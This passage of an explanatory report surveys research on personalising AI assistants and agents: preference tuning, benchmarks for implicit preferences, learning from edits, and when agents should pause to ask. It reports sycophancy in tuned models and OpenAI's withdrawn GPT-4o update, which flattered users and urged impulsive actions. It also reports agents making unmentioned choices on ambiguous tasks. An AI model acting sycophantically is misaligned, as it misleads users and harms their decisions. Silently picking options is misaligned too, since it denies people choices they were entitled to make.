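| Add demographics and experience with AI | −55 |
| Use a more flexible model of everyone, with no personal information | +111 |

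The gain from taste for particular models could be due to chance, and the gain from comments is too small to matter much in practice. With histories this short, a designer would do better to improve the general model first.

### Tuning to one person or to everyone

In September 2025, about 22 months after the original study, 530 of the same people returned to test models trained on the PRISM ratings. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had each participant talk to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

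- a generic model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters
- the same model tuned on everyone's ratings
- the same model tuned on everyone's ratings but also adapted to the individual
- an untuned Llama model given a written description of the person

To tune a model, the researchers used pairs of responses that people had rated differently. The method compares how likely the tuned and original models are to write each response:

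predicted chance that the person prefers A to B = Rₐᵇ ÷ (Rₐᵇ + R_Bᵇ)

R_A is the tuned model's probability of writing response A divided by the original model's, R_B is the same ratio for response B, and b is a setting that limits how far the tuned model moves from the original. Before tuning, both ratios are 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50 percent. If tuning doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, then with b at 1 the chance is 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80 percent. Training adjusts the model to raise the predicted chance for the responses people actually preferred.

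For the individual version, the researchers also gave the model a short learned code for each person. They trained it to predict choices with both the person's own code and a code shared by everyone, balancing the two so that it could still learn from the whole group.

| Model | Chosen as best after one response | Rating compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
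| Tuned to everyone | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three quarters of the rating gain therefore did not require tuning to the individual. The remaining 1.5 points on a 100-point scale were statistically significant, but after a full conversation, people did not rank either tuned model first significantly more often than the other. Pooling had also helped the MIT mail agents in 1994, when a new agent drew on an experienced one.

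This result doesn't show that people want nearly the same thing. The individual model had only a few old conversations to learn from, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may have adapted to people indirectly, through the topics they raised. The poor result for written descriptions is also weak evidence against using them, because the models given descriptions wrote the shortest answers, and the researchers used fairly small models and simple prompts. Current commercial assistants may use descriptions much better.

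PRISM-X also compared explicit and implicit feedback. Ratings and the amount people said they would pay for a model identified the same favorite 72 percent of the time. Explicit judgements agreed with behavior, such as which model a person spoke to first or wrote to most, only 30 to 39 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent expected by chance among four models. An assistant that inferred someone's favorite from their attention would therefore usually have been wrong.

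### Two years later

The share of returning participants who used AI daily had risen from 5 to 32 percent. Yet when the researchers showed people their 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92 percent agreed that these still represented their preferences. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalized guidance, which rose from 42 to 50 percent of participants.

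People had probably changed more than the 92 percent figure suggests. It is easy to agree with one's own earlier words, and 47 percent edited the description when invited to, though some only tidied the wording. Many descriptions were also broad, and a person can want an honest, polite assistant for years while changing their mind about how long its answers should be. Still, people preferred the models tuned on the 2023 ratings, which suggests that they still wanted much of what they had rewarded then. By comparison, CAP's users changed their meeting habits about every four months.

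Participants also rated six ways for an AI to learn about them on usefulness, comfort and control. Methods that rely on deliberate input averaged 74 out of 100, and methods that infer preferences or use background information averaged 53. Written instructions scored about 76 and ratings of answers 73, while learning from the full chat history scored 64. Tracking facial expressions or eye movements with a camera scored 36. People thought chat history would be nearly as useful as written instructions, but felt it gave them much less control.

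People gave these opinions about brief descriptions, and they may accept more watching once they see what it makes possible. But the opinions conflict with the hope behind the early interface agents that people would rather have a program watch them than tell it what they want.

### Real and simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, playing each participant from that person's profile. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real people, but they were much worse at representing individuals. A simulated user's favorite matched the real person's only 32 percent of the time when the simulated user held its own conversations, and 40 percent when GPT-4o read the real person's conversations instead. Real people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69 percent of the time, so their inconsistency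 doesn't fully explain the low match.

The order of the models also strongly affected the simulated users' rankings. After holding their own conversations, the simulated users ranked the first model best 45 percent of the time and the last one 7 percent. Real people ranked the first model best 24 percent of the time and the last one 29 percent.

In real conversations, when either the person or the model became more flattering, the other tended to do the same in the next turn. Simulated users were far more flattering from the start, and when they became more flattering, the model became less so. A company that tested an assistant only on simulated users could miss how flattery builds up with real ones.

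### Ratings that reward flattery

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them whether or not they are right. In PRISM-X, another AI model scored the conversations on a ten-point scale and found that tuning increased sycophancy by half a point. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher, after the researchers adjusted for length. Tuning also raised the scores for specificity by about half a point, and each point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher. If these relationships are causal, sycophancy added about 1.1 points to the tuned models' ratings and specificity added about 2.2. The models therefore learned something useful from the ratings as well as learning to be sycophantic.

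The tuned models' first answers were also longer, at about 355 characters compared with 306 for the generic model. The odds that a person would choose an answer rose 57 percent with every additional 100 characters. The tuned models still had an advantage after the researchers accounted for length, but it was much smaller, especially for the model tuned to everyone.

People can reward flattery that works against their own interests. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant. Those who used the sycophantic assistant rated its responses 9 percent higher and trusted it more. They also became more convinced that they had been right and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. A rating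 given right after a pleasant answer may reflect impulse more than considered preference.

People may still prefer a sycophantic assistant after trying the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, and 55 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choice may be a considered preference if they wanted a sympathetic listener.

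More flattery does not always lead to higher ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and tested whether it kept to correct answers when a simulated user repeatedly challenged them. The model ended with the correct answer 82 percent of the time when told to put accuracy first, 60 percent with no special instructions, and 9 percent when told to flatter strongly. In a separate test, 200 people discussed policy questions with these versions. They gave the accuracy-first version 3.8 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.4 for the version with no special instructions. They rated the flattering versions no higher than the version with no special instructions.

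PRISM participants had put factuality near the top of their priorities, yet the accuracy-first assistant scored lower. The ratings may not conflict with those priorities, because Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its willingness to disagree. People may have wanted the truth but disliked how the assistant told it. If so, a politer assistant could close much of the gap in scores without giving up accuracy.

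### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

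The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 10 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If it makes up 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, even though neither signal has changed.

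OpenAI described this as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so it's unclear from the account how much harm the thumbs data did alone. The company still considered the data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people may give one to an answer that solved their problem or to one that simply agreed with them.

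Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, its other evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. OpenAI gave more weight to those users than to the testers, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it could easily have favored the same flattery that the training had rewarded.

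OpenAI said that it would test for sycophancy before future releases and would block a release over concerns about behavior even if user trials looked good. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let people choose among several default personalities. It wrote that one default could not suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Users who choose a personality state their preference directly, much like users who sort the criteria in PTIME.

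## Delegated agents given vague instructions

If a chat assistant misjudges what someone wants, the person can ask again, but a delegated agent may already have ordered the wrong thing. People also tend to leave their usual preferences out of instructions, as they would with a human assistant who knows them. The agent then has to infer those preferences from its record of the person, or stop and ask.

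### Leaving out the usual preference

In *PersonalAlign*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse agents do when an instruction omits a preference. They used two months of Android phone records from 91 people, including each person's instructions and the actions that carried them out. For 775 tasks, they replaced the instruction with one that left out a preference the person had shown before. For example, someone who always shops in one app might ask for an item without naming the app.

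They compared the agent's actions with the person's recorded ones in three ways:

- *Type accuracy* is the share of steps at which the agent chose the right kind of action, such as tapping or typing.
- *Step success rate* is the share at which the whole action was right, including what the agent tapped or typed.
- *Cumulative success rate* gives more weight to earlier steps, because opening the wrong app usually ruins everything after it.

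Suppose a task has four steps, each counting half as much as the one before. An agent that gets only the last step wrong has a cumulative score of 93 percent, while one that gets only the first step wrong has 47 percent. Both have a step success rate of 75 percent.

| Measure | GPT-5.1, complete instruction | GPT-5.1, vague instruction | Qwen3-VL, complete instruction | Qwen3-VL, vague instruction |
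|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type accuracy | 51.2 | 49.3 | 52.7 | 46.6 |
| Step success rate | 26.4 | 20.3 | 26.7 | 20.6 |
| Cumulative success rate | 52.3 | 22.9 | 52.9 | 26.6 |

With vague instructions, the agents still often chose the right kind of action but got the details wrong. The cumulative score fell by about half or more, probably because the missing detail was often which app to open. Step scores were low even for complete instructions, perhaps partly because an agent that reached the same result by another route would lose points.

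Qwen3-VL did better on vague instructions when it had some of the person's history. Its cumulative score rose from 26.6 to 33.2 with recent records, and to 42.3 with a memory that grouped similar tasks and supplied a typical example. The memory recovered about 60 percent of the score the model had lost.

This test, like those of CAP, measures whether the agent does what the person did, not whether the person wanted to keep doing it. Lyu and colleagues also kept only preferences that the history clearly supported, so everyday instructions may leave gaps that are harder to fill.

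The agents were worse at judging when to offer help unprompted. In 100 situations that called for no suggestion, GPT-5.1 made one 62 percent of the time, and four of the other five models did so at least 94 percent of the time.

### Preferences that nobody stated

Phone records show the same choice many times, but a conversation may reveal a preference only once and in passing. In *PERSONAMEM-V2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) created 1,000 fictional users who asked a chatbot for everyday help. A user might ask it to polish an email that mentioned what they like to eat. When the user later made another request, the model had to pick the reply that suited them from four reasonable ones.

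Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Variants of OpenAI's GPT-5 were right 40 to 55 percent of the time. These results are from December 2025, so they don't show how well newer models would do. Accuracy also depended on the kind of preference, as these averages across all the models tested show:

| Kind of preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Typical of the person's group | 48.9% |
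| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Unusual for the person's group | 33.0% |
| Unchanged over time | 40.1% |
| Changed over time | 35.4% |
| The user's own | 42.1% |
| Somebody else's, mentioned by the user | 17.5% |

The models seem to have relied partly on stereotypes. A model can guess a typical preference from a person's age or nationality without learning anything about that individual, so the 48.9 percent score probably overstates how much the models inferred from the conversations. The lower score for changed preferences is less certain, because those results varied widely.

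The models did worst at separating the user's preferences from other people's. If someone asks for help with a friend's message, the friend's tastes end up in the user's history. GUM made a similar mistake when it treated a phishing email as evidence of the recipient's interests.

Removing irrelevant conversations cut the history to a quarter of its length but did not significantly improve accuracy. The main difficulty therefore seems to have been interpreting the evidence rather than finding it in a long record.

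A model may also fail to act on a preference it can recall. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, August 2026) gives the example of a user who likes spicy food but has just had a wisdom tooth removed. An agent asked to order dinner may choose something spicy, even though it can recall the extraction when asked directly.

The benchmark has 6,962 tasks, such as writing a message or filling in a food order, and each has hidden requirements based on a fictional user's history. The score is the average share of requirements that the agent meets. GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, scored 69.2 out of 100. About four fifths of the tasks had at least three requirements. An agent that met each requirement 69 percent of the time, independently, would fully satisfy a task with three requirements about a third of the time.

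Every model in the comparison was better at answering questions about preferences than at applying them. All of them also did worse when preferences had changed. In one case, a user had switched from three meals a day to four, but the model still planned three.

Song and colleagues improved the results without retraining the model. Their program searched the history in several ways, extracted the preferences relevant to the task, and planned how to apply them before acting. This raised the score of one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, from 66.9 to 81.9, though the model still planned three meals. The users were fictional and AI models judged the results, so these scores don't show whether real people would be satisfied.

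### When a remembered preference does not apply

These tests mostly reward agents for using what they remember, but sometimes an agent should set a preference aside. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, describe a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. An assistant that applies the remembered preference will recommend fast tracks.

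Feng and colleagues gave four models a request and one remembered preference. Each model had to decide whether to ignore the preference, mention it alongside general suggestions, or base the whole answer on it. When the right choice was to ignore it, people were correct 86 percent of the time. The models scored between 6 and 38 percent, with GPT-5 at 12 percent, even though they had been told to check whether the preference applied.

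Several irrelevant preferences at once made the task harder. People correctly ignored all of them in 75 percent of cases, while GPT-5 almost never did. Feng and colleagues concluded that more capable models are worse at this. Results from four models are weak evidence for this trend, especially since the smallest model scored lowest when there was only one preference.

Their remedy is to consider how the person would have phrased the request if they had wanted the preference applied:

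chance of an intention, given the request ∝ chance of that intention beforehand × chance of phrasing the request this way with that intention

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose this user wants rhythmic music 70 percent of the time and calm music 30 percent of the time. Suppose also that they ask for "music to help me sleep" 2 percent of the time when they want rhythmic music and 40 percent of the time when they want calm music. The products are 0.014 for rhythmic music and 0.12 for calm music, so when they make this request, the chance that they want rhythmic music is about 10 percent.

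The method raised the models' accuracy by about 35 percent and fixed nearly 80 percent of a set of bad responses from a commercial assistant.

### Counting past choices

For choices that recur often, an agent may not need a language model to interpret the record. Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, studied how an agent should choose between tools that do the same job. If someone asks for a cappuccino and six services can deliver one, the request gives the agent no reason to prefer any of them.

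Their simplest program keeps a success rate for each tool:

success rate = times the user approved the choice ÷ times the program chose the tool

If the user approved one coffee service 9 times out of 10 and another 1 time out of 4, the program picks the first. Gan and colleagues compared this program with agents that had a language model choose after reading a written record. They simulated 50 users making 500 requests each, with 60 tools in 10 categories. Some users had one fixed favorite in each category. Others chose at random, with some tools more likely than others.

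| How the agent chose | Accuracy with fixed favorites | Accuracy with mixed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the last five successful choices | 27.2% | 25.4% |
| Language model with a full log of past choices | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Counts alone | 72.1% | 33.3% |
| Counts, plus a check for a tool named in the request | 82.5% | 41.6% |
| The same check, with occasional trials of less familiar tools | 84.3% | 46.2% |

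The full log contained every tool's attempts and successes, so the language model had the same information as the counting method but used it less well. But with mixed preferences, simple counting had almost no advantage. One reason is that a tool the program has never tried is given a success rate of zero. Once another tool in the category has succeeded, a program that relies only on counts will never try the untried one, even if the user would choose it more often. The most accurate version in the table avoids this by adding a bonus for tools it has rarely used.

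Scores for mixed preferences also have a lower ceiling, as with the professor who picks at random among equally good meeting times.

A program that relies on counts alone can't follow an instruction such as "order it from HouseBrew", which is why checking whether the instruction named a tool helped. The counts also depend on feedback. The simulated users told the program after every choice whether it was right, but a real person may accept the coffee without comment.

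### Learning from edits

A count doesn't help much when an agent is drafting an email, because there is no short list of options to choose from. The principal's corrections can provide evidence instead. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to learn from one form of implicit feedback, the changes people make to an agent's drafts before using them.

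After each substantial edit, a language model writes a short explanation of it, such as "prefers bullet points", and stores it with a representation of the document's content. For a new document, the agent finds the most similar earlier ones, combines their explanations and follows the combined version. It can therefore learn that someone writes informally to friends but formally to a manager. The person can also read and correct the explanations.

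The aim is to reduce *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final version. Counted in words, the distance from "Best regards" to "Thanks" is 2 (one substitution and one deletion).

Gao and colleagues tested the method on summaries and emails, with GPT-4 simulating a user who edited 200 drafts in each task. The user's preferences depended on where the source document came from, which the agent had to infer from the text. The user edited less with this method than with the alternatives they tried.

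Song and colleagues' later benchmark includes similar evidence, such as users repeatedly shortening long drafts. Its results suggest that the agent has to both explain an edit correctly and apply the preference to the next task.

Edit distance is also an imperfect measure of dissatisfaction. Deleting a mistaken "not" counts as one change but may matter more than trimming a whole paragraph. An edit may also correct a fact rather than express a taste, so the agent could learn a preference the person doesn't have.

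An unedited draft is even harder to interpret. If the person changes little or nothing, the method stores the preference it just used as if the person had confirmed it. This was reasonable in the simulation, because GPT-4 checked every draft against the user's preferences, but a real person might be too rushed to edit a draft they dislike.

### Agreement, habit or inattention

Use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides evidence about what such acceptance means. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action by default, but they could also let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

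Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Instead of approving each action, which lets them stop a mistake at the prompt, they let the agent run and interrupt it when needed. The figures fit that explanation, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. More interruptions also don't show that people catch the mistakes that matter most.

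Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests when they review actions one by one. They may agree with these requests, since most commands are routine. But the same users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, so they are willing to refuse when they have something substantial to consider.

One way to tell agreement from inattention is to ask people to approve something they shouldn't want. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. If approval reflected agreement, it shouldn't have become more common just because people had already answered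 many requests.

Suppose 1 command in 100 is dangerous, and people approve 97 percent of safe commands and 86 percent of dangerous ones. An approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous from 1 percent to about 0.9 percent. After 50 requests, an approval would barely lower that chance. A refusal is much more informative because people rarely refuse.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Even so, the decline within sessions is good evidence of inattention, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

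An agent that learned from these approvals would have the same problem as the MIT calendar manager, which treated every accepted suggestion as the user's own choice. Turning on automatic approval is probably more deliberate, but it shows that a person doesn't want to be asked, not that they agree with each command that follows.

About 32 percent of users' interruptions gave Claude Code missing technical context or corrections, and only 5 percent changed the requirements. Claude Code also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of its stops). Another 13 percent of its stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though this doesn't show that it asked at the right moments.

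### Pausing for a choice

People can't object to a choice if they don't know the agent made one. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) found this problem when four blind or low-vision people used a web agent for a week. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning that they differed in flavor and ratings.

The agent reported that it had completed 484 tasks. In 182 of them, the instruction lacked necessary details or fit several options, and the agent went ahead without asking. The researchers later reviewed a sample of such tasks with the participants. In 95 percent of cases, the participants had not realized that there were other valid options, so their silence could not have been evidence that they liked the result.

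Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that pauses for such choices. At each step, a model checks whether the instruction is incomplete or several options fit it. If so, Morae first checks whether it has enough information for the person to choose. For the sparkling water, it would search and sort by price before pausing, because asking about flavor is of little use until Morae has found which flavors cost the same. It then shows the options in a form that works with a screen reader.

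The researchers tested Morae on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause. It paused at the right step in about 70 percent of the tasks that required one, compared with 59 percent for Operator, OpenAI's web agent, so asking more often helped with unclear instructions. But about 40 percent of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or too early, and asking more often got in the way when instructions were clear. On tasks that needed no pause, Morae succeeded 45 percent of the time and Operator 56 percent.

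Ten other blind or low-vision people then used Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the simpler agent on which the researchers had based Morae. The table shows averages per person:

| | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the person's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Time | 56 seconds | 87 seconds | 129 seconds |

All ten participants preferred Morae, even though it took longest. The study compared the agents' results with what people wanted, which the tests based on recorded actions could not do. But the study was small, and people trying an agent for two hours may mind questions less than those who use it every day. Morae also gave better audio feedback than the other agents, so the pauses may explain only part of the preference.

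One participant wanted Morae to show how confident it was in the options it suggested, to help them decide when to take over. Another was comfortable with fewer pauses but thought other people might want more, and suggested letting each user choose. Peng and colleagues propose replacing Morae's yes-or-no decision about pausing with a score for how necessary a pause is. The score needed to trigger a pause could vary with the person and the action, so Morae would pause more readily before a payment than before scrolling down a page.
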